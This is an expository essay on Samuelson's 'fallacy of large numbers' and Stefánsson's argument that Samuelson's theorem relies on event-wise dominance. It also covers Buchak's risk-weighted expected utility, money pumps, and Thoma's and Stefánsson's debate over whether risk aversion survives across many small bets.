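# Stefánsson on Samuelson's "fallacy of large numbers": can it be rational to refuse one good bet and accept a hundred?

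## Samuelson's bet, his theorem, and three ways to read it

Decision theorists have long disputed whether there is safety in numbers. Many people would refuse a favourable bet because it is too risky to take once, but would gladly take a long run of the same bet, trusting the wins to outweigh the losses. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy of large numbers and proved that it conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

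The proof has long bothered people because the long run of bets can look like a very good offer. If refusing the long run is irrational, and the proof ties the long run to the single bet, then perhaps refusing the single bet is irrational too, and ordinary caution about money is a mistake. In *Is risk aversion irrational?* (online 2018, in print 2020), the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson answers that the argument depends on a principle that defenders of risk aversion already have reason to reject. A person is risk averse, as the term is used here, if she is disposed to refuse some bets whose expected gain is positive, whatever her reasons for refusing.

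### A coin toss at lunch

Samuelson offered some lunch colleagues a bet on one coin toss. He would pay a colleague $200 if the side they chose came up, and they would pay him $100 if it didn't. The colleague's expected gain is half of $200 minus half of $100, or $50. One colleague, whom Samuelson describes as a distinguished scholar with no claim to advanced mathematical skills, declined because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain". But he offered to take a hundred such bets, explaining that the law of large numbers would make that "a darn good bet".

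At first sight, the figures support the colleague. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. He comes out ahead if he wins at least 34 of them, and the chance that he wins fewer is about 1 in 2,300. The worst case is losing all hundred tosses, and with them $10,000, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰. Samuelson stipulates that the colleague cannot stop partway through the hundred bets.

### Two models of risk aversion

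Expected utility theory ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. If an option leads to outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u measures how desirable each outcome is to the person choosing. The outcomes here are levels of total wealth. A risk-averse person, on this theory, has a concave utility function: it rises less steeply as she gets richer, so that each further dollar is worth a little less to her than the one before. The colleague's remark translates directly. At his wealth w, the drop to w − 100 would cost him more utility than the climb to w + 200 would bring, so an even chance of one or the other is worse than staying put.

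Some critics find this an odd description of caution. As Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reports, they think that two people could value every dollar alike, agree about the odds, and still differ over a gamble, simply because one of them dislikes taking chances. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which she defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), makes room for that difference by adding a risk function r. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write P(≥xᵢ) for the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ. Then

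REU = u(x₁) + r(P(≥x₂))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(≥xₙ))·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The sum starts from the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting it. When r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. The standard risk-averse example is r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter.

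When utility is linear in money, REU with r(p) = p² is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from the same gamble, because the worse draw reaches x only if both draws do, which has probability P(≥x)². For the colleague's bet, both draws win with probability 1/4 and at least one loses with probability 3/4, so the REU is (1/4)($200) − (3/4)($100) = −$25. A person with this risk function therefore refuses the bet, even though a dollar is worth the same to her at any level of wealth.

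She would also refuse two bets, which she values at −$12.50. She values three at about +$9.40 and a hundred at about +$4,155. (Samuelson mentions that his colleague also refused two tosses.) So REU, unlike expected-utility theory, can accommodate someone who refuses the single bet at every level of wealth and still accepts the package.

### The theorem and its proof

Summaries of Samuelson's theorem tend to omit one of its conditions. Suppose that at every level of wealth within some range, taking a certain bet gives a person lower expected utility than abstaining. Then no package of independent bets of that kind can have a favourable expected utility, provided it keeps her wealth within that range.

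For a hundred of the colleague's bets, the condition has to hold at every level of wealth the first 99 could produce, which Stefánsson calculates as a range from $9,900 below the colleague's present wealth to $19,800 above it. He suggests that readers who share the colleague's preferences ask themselves whether they would see a single toss any differently if they had paid $10,000 less, or $20,000 more, off their mortgage.

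The proof runs backwards from the last bet. Let W₉₉ be the colleague's wealth after 99 bets. Whatever W₉₉ turns out to be, it lies within the range, so adding one more bet would lower his expected utility. The bets are independent, so the first 99 results tell him nothing about the last toss. Since the hundredth bet makes things worse after every possible result of the first 99, it makes things worse on average:

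E[u(W₁₀₀)] < E[u(W₉₉)].

The same reasoning shows that 99 bets are worse than 98, that 98 are worse than 97, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none. Therefore a hundred are worse than none. Samuelson argues that if one measures the stakes in utility instead of dollars, every toss is an unfair game, and a series of unfair games is itself unfair. The step from "worse after every possible result" to "worse on average" is valid within expected utility theory. Stefánsson's reply concerns whether it holds outside that theory.

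Samuelson's own verbal sketch starts with the first bet. He writes that whoever accepts two tosses has made the unwise decision to accept one and still has to decide about the second. Buchak objects that a person who knows more bets are coming may have a reason to take the first that she would lack if it stood alone. The objection is fair against the sketch, but it doesn't apply to the backward version, which starts with the last bet, when no more bets are coming.

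One family of utility functions makes the result easy to check. Let u(w) = −e^(−aw), where a is a positive number. Utility is always negative here, so it is convenient to speak of disutility, e^(−aw), which the person wants to keep small. Winning $200 multiplies disutility by e^(−200a), and losing $100 multiplies it by e^(100a). On average one bet multiplies it by

m = (e^(−200a) + e^(100a))/2.

Present wealth does not appear in m, so the verdict on the bet is the same for rich and poor. Taking n independent bets multiplies expected disutility by mⁿ, so a person refuses both one bet and a hundred if m is above 1, and accepts both if m is below 1. m equals 1 at a ≈ 0.0048. At a = 0.005, m ≈ 1.008, so she narrowly refuses one bet and refuses a hundred more firmly, since m¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.3. At a = 0.004, m ≈ 0.97, so she accepts one bet and likes a hundred even more.

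At a = 0.005, nearly all of the package's expected disutility comes from outcomes with 26 wins or fewer, which together have a chance of less than one in a million. The outcomes that contribute most have about 18 wins and a loss of around $4,600. The colleague was right that such results are extremely improbable, but this utility function makes them so bad that refusing the package still has higher expected utility.

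The colleague might have appealed to a different rule, since he had said that he was "virtually sure to come out ahead". Samuelson considers the principle that one should choose whichever option will more probably leave one better off. Under this principle, the colleague should accept the package, but he should also accept two tosses, which he had declined, and a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept.

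Worse, the rule can rank options in a circle. Let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, and let Z be a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. By the rule, X beats doing nothing and doing nothing beats Z. But Z also beats X, because Z gives the better result unless X yields a $1 gain and Z a $1 loss, which happens only about 26% of the time.

### Adding risks and subdividing them

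Samuelson uses an example from insurance to show what is right in the idea of safety in numbers. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same, while a loss becomes less probable. The protection comes from sharing the risks among more people, not merely from insuring more ships.

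The colleague added risks by asking for a hundred full-size bets. He should have asked to split the original bet into a hundred smaller ones, each winning $2 or losing $1. Together these have the same $50 expected gain as the original toss and the same worst case, a $100 loss, but the chance of any loss falls from one half to 1 in 2,300. The person with a = 0.005, who refuses both the single toss and the hundred large ones, accepts this offer because it multiplies her expected disutility by about 0.78. A smooth utility function is almost a straight line over a range of a few dollars, so a small enough favourable bet also raises expected utility. The theorem, applied in reverse, then implies that a series of such bets does too.

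### When the wealth condition fails

In his last footnote, Samuelson warns against applying the theorem too broadly. A person who refuses one bet at her present wealth might accept it if she were richer. In that case, a long series may well be worth taking, provided that losses at the bottom of the wealth scale are not infinitely bad for her.

A person can refuse one toss and accept two without committing a fallacy. Suppose every dollar above her present wealth adds 1 unit of utility and every dollar below it subtracts 2.5. One toss is worth ½(200) − ½(250) = −25, so she refuses. Two tosses are worth ¼(400) + ½(100) − ¼(500) = +25, so she accepts. She maximises expected utility in both choices. The theorem does not apply to her because she would take the single bet if she were $100 richer.

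Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a series of good bets that one would refuse singly is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, summarises one of the results behind this, which is that a person's decision on every gamble stays the same regardless of wealth only if their utility function is a straight line or exponential. The example with a = 0.005 was therefore rather special.

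Hammarlid describes the general case as a competition between the probability of a bad total, which shrinks exponentially as the package grows, and the pain of a bad total, which may grow faster than the probability shrinks. For Samuelson's bet, Hammarlid's theorem gives the familiar threshold of about 0.0048. If a person always has some use for more money, and her disutility from a loss of L dollars stays below a fixed multiple of e^(cL) for some c under that threshold, she will accept the package once it contains enough bets.

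But many economists assume utility functions that fail this test, and for those functions the conclusion reverses. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies people with decreasing absolute risk aversion, who grow more tolerant of a fixed-size bet as they get richer. Absolute risk aversion measures how sharply the utility function curves at a given wealth (in the exponential family it is the constant a).

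Whelan mainly uses the function u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion, and excludes packages that could leave a person with negative wealth. With γ = 2, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two, and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $420 would therefore accept one bet but refuse two, which is the opposite of what a reader might expect from the footnote.

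These results are compatible. Ross allows long series of bets that could end in large negative wealth, so Ross's result requires a limit on how bad losses can get. Whelan rules out negative wealth, and for γ above 1, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Whelan's proof also covers only bets small enough for a second-order approximation. For larger bets, the evidence is numerical calculations with this one family of functions. So an expected-utility maximiser can refuse one bet and take many, but whether she does depends on the shape of her utility function far from her present wealth.

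This probably does not justify the actual colleague's choices. Whelan considers a person with $10,001, just enough to cover the worst case. He would refuse the package only if his γ were above 8.5, and the single toss only if it were above 48. Empirical estimates of γ are far lower than either. Anyone with a utility function in this family who accepts the package would therefore readily accept the single toss. Even allowing for $100 in the early 1960s being worth about $1,000 today, Whelan thinks the colleague was either joking or not an expected-utility maximiser.

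### Three readings

The theorem shows that a person cannot refuse the single bet throughout the range, accept the package, and also maximise expected utility. People have disagreed about which of these three is at fault.

On one view, which Stefánsson attributes to the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, the colleague's mistake was to refuse the single toss. Stefánsson quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who calls the package of a hundred tosses "so attractive that no sane person would reject it". If the package is that good, and consistency requires the same answer to both offers, the colleague should have accepted the single toss too.

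In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler also asked subjects about repeated plays of a simple gamble. They varied the amount at risk on a single play while holding the distribution of returns for the whole package constant. The subjects minded the change, though someone who cared only about the package should not have. Benartzi and Thaler call this myopic loss aversion, meaning that people dwell on the loss they might suffer on one play instead of looking at the total. Many who had declined the repeated gamble accepted it when they were shown the distribution of possible totals.

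This is decent evidence that people misjudge packages of bets, though it complicates the lunch story. The colleague saw the appeal of a hundred bets unaided, whereas many of these subjects refused the repeated gamble until they saw the totals. Their change of mind suggests that they first understood the offer poorly. It does not show that someone who understands the distribution and still refuses is irrational.

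The opposite view is that both of the colleague's answers were sensible and expected utility theory is wrong. The psychologist Lola Lopes called his decision "eminently sensible" and counted the theory's implication that it was irrational among the strongest arguments against the theory. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) gives the fullest version of the case. Expected utility theory can explain refusing a modest bet only by the curvature of the utility function, and the curvature required is enormous. A person who refuses the toss values each of the next $200, on average, at no more than half of what she values each of her last $100. If she would refuse it at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must at least halve with every $300 she gains.

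The real rate is faster. Rabin calculates that the colleague would have to value a dollar about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much if he were $10,000 poorer (the exponential function at its dividing line gives the same number). He would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

Samuelson had defended the theory's attention to remote possibilities by saying that "epsilon ain't zero." Rabin replies that in this case it might as well be zero. The chance of losing more than $1,000 on the package is 1 in 62,000, and a loss of that size does not merit such dread. His own explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses relative to one's current wealth more heavily than gains. It resembles the kinked utility function described above, except that the kink moves as the person's wealth changes. She can therefore refuse the single toss at any level of wealth and still accept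 a hundred pooled together. This explains the colleague's choices well, but Rabin's argument is about behaviour and does not settle whether those choices are justified.

Samuelson faulted the combination of refusing one toss and accepting a hundred. His colleague had told him that he agreed with the founders of expected utility theory, and that theory rules out accepting a hundred tosses if one would refuse a single toss throughout the range. As Stefánsson points out, Samuelson did not take his result to show that risk aversion is irrational, and the theorem alone does not support that claim. A person who refuses both the single toss and the package can satisfy expected utility theory, as the person with a = 0.005 does.

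To show that she is irrational, one must add the premise that it is irrational to refuse the package. The theorem cannot supply this premise, because it only extends a refusal of one bet to a refusal of many. Kahneman and Rabin do supply it, as a judgement about how good the offer is. Someone who accepts that judgement and is sure that rational people maximise expected utility will conclude that it is irrational to refuse the single toss at every level of wealth in the range. Someone who accepts it but is sure that a rational person may refuse the toss at all those levels will conclude, with Rabin, that expected utility theory is wrong.

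## Stefánsson's reply: the argument depends on event-wise dominance

Samuelson's theorem is about people who maximise expected utility, so anyone who doubts expected utility theory can ignore the theorem. An argument against such a doubter has to start from premises she might accept. Stefánsson looks for the weakest premises that still yield Samuelson's conclusion, and then asks whether a defender of risk aversion should accept them.

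### Two repairs

Buchak's objection to Samuelson's sketch was that the colleague might take the first toss because he knows more are coming. Stefánsson therefore starts from the last toss. If the colleague would refuse the hundredth toss however the first 99 turned out, and knows this, then the 99th is in effect the last, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

This repair is open to a different objection, which Stefánsson takes from a 2007 paper by John Aloysius. The colleague said he would take an all-or-nothing package, but the backward argument describes someone who is offered the tosses one at a time and may stop whenever he likes. Refusing each toss in a sequence is not obviously the same as refusing the whole package.

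Aloysius sees nothing wrong with the colleague's choices or with expected utility theory. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2012) report in *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays* that Aloysius showed expected-utility models can capture those choices if the colleague judges the package by its total outcome. But Samuelson's proof already judges packages that way, so such a model must either let the colleague accept the toss at some level of wealth in the range or attach utility to something other than final wealth. Stefánsson answers the separate complaint about sequences with an axiom that compares packages directly.

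### The argument from axioms

Write Bₙ for a package of n tosses, so that B₀ is no bet at all. The argument has three premises:

- **Refusal.** At every level of wealth the first 99 tosses could produce, the colleague prefers what he has to what he has plus one toss.
- **Dominance.** If, for every result Bₙ could produce, a person prefers that result to the same result plus one more toss, she should prefer Bₙ to Bₙ₊₁.
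- **Transitivity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she should prefer X to Z.

Refusal is an empirical claim about one man's preferences. Dominance and Transitivity are claims about what rationality requires.

Suppose the colleague has taken one toss. He is now either $200 up or $100 down, and by Refusal he would rather not toss again in either case. So by Dominance, he should prefer one toss to two. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 99 tosses to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to preferring no tosses to one. By transitivity, he should prefer no bet to the package of a hundred.

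Stefánsson also assumes, as is usual in backward induction, that the colleague is certain he will act on his preferences at each point. If the colleague decides on the tosses one at a time, he needs this certainty to infer from his dislike of the hundredth toss that the 99th will be the last. Comparing packages of tosses does not seem to require it. Refusal already covers a toss with nothing after it, at every level of wealth in the range, so we can use Dominance to rank 98 tosses above 99 without predicting later choices. Doubts about whether people can predict their own conduct are therefore not enough to defeat the argument.

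The psychologists Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel had published a similar set of axioms decades earlier, in *Risk: The Long and the Short* (1983). They explained reversals like the colleague's by arguing that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and that their preferences can flip when that point moves. They considered the axioms "unobjectionable on normative grounds". Stefánsson agrees with them that the premises are weaker than expected utility theory, but he thinks Dominance looked harmless to them because they did not separate two principles that share the name.

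### States and events

In decision theory, a state is a description of the world that settles everything relevant. For a hundred tosses, a state lists the result of every toss. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the bettor wins the first toss.

State-wise dominance is the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some, you should prefer it. Hardly anyone disputes this. Event-wise dominance is more demanding. It requires you to prefer an option overall if you can divide the possibilities into events and would prefer that option given each event, even though the events may leave much risk unresolved.

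The argument's premise is a case of event-wise dominance. It divides the possibilities by the results of the first n tosses and leaves the next toss open. State-wise dominance could not replace it, because a state also fixes the next toss. In half of the states, the colleague wins that toss, and the larger package leaves him $200 better off than the smaller one. He can therefore prefer the larger package without violating state-wise dominance.

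The person with r(p) = p² and linear utility shows how event-wise dominance fails. If she wins the first toss, she has $200, and she values that plus a second toss at only $175. If she loses, she has −$100, and a second toss would lower the value to −$125. She would therefore refuse the second toss either way. Yet she values a single toss at −$25 and a package of two at −$12.50, so she prefers the package to the single toss.

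The explanation is how she weights the worst result, losing both tosses. If she valued the second toss separately after each result of the first and then combined the answers, a loss of $200 would have a weight of 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, and the two tosses would be worth −$50 to her. When she values the package as a whole, the same loss has a weight of 7/16. A loss that follows a win leaves her $100 ahead, so she weights it as a middling result for the package. This effect grows with more tosses. After any result of the first 99, she would pay up to $25 to avoid the hundredth toss, but in advance, including it adds about $46 to the value of the package.

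### A lottery with a hundred tickets

Stefánsson's own example needs no repeated bets. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets at random, and two options pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Suppose you learn that the ticket is somewhere from 1 to 34. B now guarantees $2,400, while A might leave you with nothing, and a cautious person could reasonably choose B. If the ticket is from 35 to 100, the options pay the same and you should be indifferent. Event-wise dominance therefore requires anyone who would choose B in the first case to prefer B before learning anything. But at that stage both options will probably pay nothing. Choosing A raises the chance of nothing only from 66% to 67% and the expected payment from $816 to $1,155, so the same cautious person might well prefer A.

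REU permits this reversal, but not with every risk function. With r(p) = p², A is worth about $3,297 once you know the ticket is from 1 to 34, so A ranks higher both before and after the news. With any power function, the news leaves the ranking unchanged, because going from 34 tickets to a hundred multiplies the weights on the two prizes by the same factor.

The function r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^0.3 behaves differently because it is very steep near certainty, so even a small chance of the worst outcome counts heavily. Given that the ticket is between 1 and 34, A is worth about $2,285 and B $2,400. Over all hundred tickets, A is worth about $396 and B about $281. Someone with this function and linear utility also shares the colleague's preferences, because she values a single toss at about −$44 and a hundred tosses at about $3,000.

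An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky is good evidence that many people choose this way, though it cannot settle whether doing so is rational. *Network approach for decision making under risk* reports that when they offered subjects a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. When they offered an 80% chance of 4,000 or 3,000 for certain, 80% chose the certain 3,000. At least 45% must therefore have made both choices.

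Stefánsson offers a more general argument on that question. If tickets 1 to 34 are divided further, into ticket 1 and tickets 2 to 34, B is no longer better in every event, because A is better on tickets 2 to 34. Similarly, the smaller package of tosses is no longer better in every event once the division includes the result of the extra toss. It is unclear why the coarser division should decide the matter. State-wise dominance is appealing because of the thought that a reason to prefer one option must lie in some state where that option does better, and there are such states for both A and the larger package.

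This shows that a person who violates event-wise dominance can have a reason for her choice, but not that the reason is good enough. A defender of the principle can point out that the colleague considered the possible $200 win when he thought about the extra toss after each result, and found it insufficient every time. To justify a different answer in advance, the colleague has to say that the toss plays a different role within the package, as it does in the calculation with 7/16 and 9/16. The disagreement is about whether a rational person may care about that role.

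Stefánsson also mentions an objection to Dominance that is unrelated to risk aversion. Dietrich and List base it on the two-envelope paradox. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and swapping seems better whatever amount yours contains, even though the situation is symmetrical. The paradox is a problem only when there are infinitely many possible amounts. The colleague's package has 101 possible totals, so the colleague could accept this objection and still face Samuelson's argument.

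### The link to the sure-thing principle

Stefánsson shows that event-wise dominance is very close to Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that critics of expected utility theory usually attack. Under this principle, a preference between two options must not depend on what their shared result is in the states where both have the same result.

Suppose options f and g differ only if event E occurs, and you find f at least as good as g. Assume your preferences given an event are complete, meaning that you can always rank two options or call them equal. If you strictly preferred g given E, event-wise dominance would make you prefer g overall, since the options tie outside E. You don't, so you must find f at least as good given E. Replacing the result they share outside E with another shared result changes nothing inside E, so you still find f at least as good given E. The options still tie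 outside E, so event-wise dominance again makes f at least as good as g overall, as the sure-thing principle requires.

The ticket lottery illustrates the connection. Suppose tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 instead of $0 under both options. B now pays $2,400 for certain, and the person with the steep risk function values A at about $1,922, so she prefers B. She preferred A when those tickets paid nothing, even though the only change was to a result that the options share.

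This is a form of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) explain that people with such preferences care more about removing the last 1% chance of getting nothing than about reducing a much larger chance by the same amount.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, compare options given an event as Savage did, by giving them identical results outside that event. Event-wise dominance defined this way is equivalent to Savage's axiom if preferences are complete and transitive. They call it "interim" dominance, because some uncertainty remains, and distinguish it from dominance after all uncertainty is resolved.

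Rank-dependent theories, including REU, weaken this same axiom. Wakker (1996) concluded that all the versions axiomatized by then departed from expected utility theory only by relaxing the sure-thing principle. So although Tversky and Bar-Hillel were right that their premises were weaker than the full expected utility theory, those premises include nearly everything that the theory's critics reject.

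### How far the reply goes

Stefánsson replies that using Samuelson's argument to show that Allais-type risk aversion is irrational begs the question, because the argument assumes event-wise dominance, which already rules out such risk aversion. This reply doesn't show that the colleague is rational, since event-wise dominance might still be a requirement of rationality.

Stefánsson overstates the point when he writes that anyone who thinks risk aversion permissible should reject Samuelson's claim. On his own definition, a person who refuses the toss only because of her concave utility function is also risk averse. She can accept event-wise dominance and refuse both the toss and the package without disagreeing with Samuelson. The reply matters for people whose caution depends on the overall pattern of risk. They don't have to adopt Buchak's theory, because Stefánsson and Bradley offer an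 alternative that rejects a separate risk function and treats attitudes to risk as desires about how chances are distributed.

The strongest independent support for event-wise dominance comes from choices over time, as Stefánsson acknowledges. Take the person with r(p) = p² again, and suppose she has a package of 99 tosses. A dealer offers to add a hundredth for $10. Adding it is worth $46 to her, so she pays. After the 99 tosses, the dealer offers to cancel the last one for another $10, and she pays again, because the toss alone is now worth −$25 to her. Philosophers call this scheme a money pump, because she ends up $20 poorer than if she had ignored both offers, however the coins fell.

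She can avoid this one through sophisticated choice, which means choosing now in the light of what she predicts she will prefer later. Since she foresees cancelling the last toss, she won't pay to add it. But her foresight exposes her to another scheme. Suppose she holds all hundred tosses and has the right to cancel the last one free of charge. Expecting to use that right, she would pay up to about $46 now to be rid of it, although she could keep all hundred tosses for nothing simply by not cancelling. (The package that the colleague said he would take leaves no room for either scheme, because he could not stop partway. The schemes count against his preferences, not against his choice at lunch.)

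Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a recent argument of this type in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They show that people who dislike betting when the chances are unknown face "anticipated preference reversals". Such people prefer X to Y while knowing that they would prefer Y to X if they learned that some proposition is true, and also if they learned that it is false. Elga and Gustafsson then argue that anyone with such a reversal is open to a money pump. Their argument does not need the usual assumption that a rational person expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice.

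Their topic is ambiguity, but the person who prefers two tosses to one reverses her preference in the same way, since she would prefer to stop at one whether she learned that she had won the first toss or lost it. *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the connection with time. For the class of preferences it covers, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to the existence of consistent conditional valuations, and the paper takes this as a sign that the principle may be too strong for decisions over time.

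The main way to escape these schemes is resolute choice, which means picking the best overall plan at the start and keeping to it. A resolute person takes all hundred tosses and pays the dealer nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects that if she still prefers to cancel the last toss, all things considered, it is irrational for her not to cancel it. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she in effect concedes that her original preferences were defective. And if she now cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, she needs to explain why a past decision should matter to her.

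This is a serious difficulty at the hundredth toss. The extra toss was attractive in advance because the other 99 might offset a loss, but by now their results are known and that chance is gone. A defender of resolute choice has to say that features of the original gamble can still give her a reason to go on. Gustafsson rules such reasons out, but admits that this substantially restricts what a rational person may care about and goes beyond purely formal decision theory. So the dynamic arguments count against rejecting event-wise dominance, but they too rely on a premise that people who reject it can dispute.

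Someone who wins that dispute still has to decide how many bets belong in one plan. Stefánsson concedes that a complete defence of the colleague would also have to justify judging the single toss on its own, and he leaves that task open.

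## Does risk aversion disappear when a bet is one of many?

Samuelson offered his colleague one toss, but the colleague would face many other risks in his life, such as investing his savings, choosing jobs and taking minor gambles. If he is willing to take many favourable bets together, it is unclear why he should judge this toss alone instead of as one more bet in a very large package. Stefánsson raised the question in 2018 because theories that reject event-wise dominance let the value of a toss depend on the other risks a person faces. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Thoma argues that Buchak's theory has no good answer to this problem.

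### A lifetime of small bets

Thoma models the colleague as an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² and linear utility. The value he puts on a gamble, the average of the worse of two draws, equals the expected gain minus half the average gap between the draws. For n tosses the expected gain is $50n. The gap grows only with the square root of n, roughly, because wins and losses partly cancel. The sure sum worth as much to him as n tosses is therefore about

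50n − 84.6√n dollars.

The formula is rough for one or two tosses. The package of a hundred, at about $4,155, works out at $41.55 a toss, and ten thousand tosses at about $49.15 each, which is nearly the full expected gain. (Thoma prints $4,004.56 for the hundred. The exact calculation gives $4,154.77, but the argument is unaffected, since it requires only that the value per toss rise towards $50.)

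The argument has three premises. The first is that everyone makes a long series of small risky choices. Thoma's examples are whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, and whether to order a reliably bland lunch or one that may be great or unpleasant.

The second is that a description of a choice should include everything that could change what you choose. Decision theorists call the complete description the "grand-world" problem. Nobody can work through it in practice, so Thoma adopts a test from the philosopher James Joyce, which says it is rational to rely on a simplified description only if you have good reason to think the complete one would lead you to the same choice.

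The third premise is resolute choice. Many critics of expected utility theory already accept it, because it keeps them from paying to avoid their own later decisions.

Suppose the colleague can commute by train, which has the same possible utilities as his toss, or cycle, which is the safe option. If he plans two days together, he cycles on both, because two tosses are worth −$12.50 to him. If he plans three, he takes the train every day. He also takes every risk if he plans two commutes and one lunch together, even though the food doesn't affect the trains. The colleague therefore fails Joyce's test when he considers one toss alone. In the grand-world problem, a resolute REU maximiser accepts nearly every favourable small bet, just as a risk-neutral person would.

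Thoma conjectures that many different small gambles would have the same effect as many repeats of one. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, states a theorem to that effect for continuous risk functions. If enough other gambles of limited variance accompany a choice, the option with the higher expected value also has the higher REU. Wilkinson leaves out a necessary condition, that the other gambles must not dwindle. An endless series of ever-smaller bets, with pennies at stake in total, would leave the single toss worth about −$25. The number of gambles needed depends on the stakes, so very large decisions can be exceptions.

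This is a problem for Buchak's theory because the examples that motivate it mostly involve small stakes. If people who follow the theory behave like risk-neutral people whenever the stakes are small, expected utility theory describes the same behaviour more simply, and the risk function describes only what they would do in hypothetical one-off choices. Thoma thinks any theory that counts the colleague's choices as rational has the same problem.

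A defender could drop the second premise and let people choose how far ahead to look. But then someone may refuse every toss when considering them one at a time and accept them all when considering them three at a time, with no change in their risk function. A very cautious person with a long horizon may accept a toss that a less cautious person with a short horizon refuses. Buchak meant the risk function to capture a stable trait, how prudent or venturesome a person is, but on this version it no longer predicts on its own what anyone will do.

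According to Thoma, dropping resoluteness has a similar result. A person who need not be resolute can accept all, some or none of the tosses and still avoid a sure loss, as long as she doesn't pay to bind herself.

### The colleague against himself

Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, accepts for the sake of argument that Samuelson's colleague must take future bets into account. But he objects that the colleague cannot choose them now. Someone who orders the vegan meal for a conference dinner two weeks away makes it awkward to eat anything else, but he can still change his mind on the night. Likewise, the colleague can intend to accept a future bet and still refuse it when it is offered.

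Suppose the colleague is offered one toss a day for a hundred days and learns each result before the next offer. He would refuse the toss on day 100, and because he foresees this, backward induction leads him to refuse on every earlier day too. He therefore gains nothing, though at the outset he would have valued all hundred tosses together at $4,155.

The steps are familiar from the argument against the colleague's preferences, but Stefánsson uses them to predict what a rational person with those preferences would do. He describes the situation as a noncooperative game, meaning one without binding agreements, in which the players are the colleague on different days. His payoff table looks at one day's choice and supposes, for simplicity, that the colleague acts alike on all the others. It gives only the order of preference, but with r(p) = p² the entries have dollar values:

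| | He accepts on all other days | He refuses on all other days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: accept | $4,155 | −$25 |
| Day 1: refuse | $4,109 | $0 |
| Day 100: accept | winnings so far, less $25 | −$25 |
| Day 100: refuse | winnings so far | $0 |

On day 1, he would gain about $46 by accepting if he could count on himself to accept on later days. He can't, because on day 100 refusing is better in both columns. Yet on day 100, unless the first 99 tosses have gone very badly, he would still rather have accepted every day than refused every day.

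That is the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers two arrested accomplices, held separately, the same deal for confessing. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

Stefánsson also compares the outcome to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin a shared pasture. The remedy is some form of coercion. The colleague would pay to replace the hundred separate choices with a single choice between taking all the bets and taking none, or to have someone stop him from refusing any, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. With r(p) = p², he would pay almost $4,155 for either.

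Stefánsson thinks the colleague is unfortunate but not irrational. The colleague would have done better with different preferences, but that alone gives him no reason to change them. Stefánsson also thinks this answers Thoma's worry about prediction. A rational person with these preferences refuses each toss whether she considers one day or all hundred, so we can predict her choice without knowing how far ahead she is thinking.

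### How much resoluteness would cost

Stefánsson allows that several of the late days may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, but with r(p) = p² only day 100 does. The tragedy is therefore easy to prevent, because the colleague would accept each earlier toss if he knew he would take all the later ones. Accepting would then be worth $12.50 to him on day 99 and about $22 on day 98, and the gain is larger on every earlier day.

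So he has to bind himself only once. He could give $30 to a friend who would return it only if he takes the hundredth toss. On day 100 he would then accept, because refusing would cost him $30 and the toss seems to him only $25 worse than not betting. Since he can foresee this, he would accept willingly on all the other days and get his $30 back at the end.

A resolute person takes the last toss without needing the deposit. Stefánsson objects, much as Gustafsson does, that it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time. He doesn't try to prove this in general, but he compares the colleague's game to a prisoner's dilemma between two strangers. The colleague can't choose for himself on another day, just as he can't choose for another person. So if resoluteness is rational in his game, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be rational for the strangers, which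 most philosophers deny.

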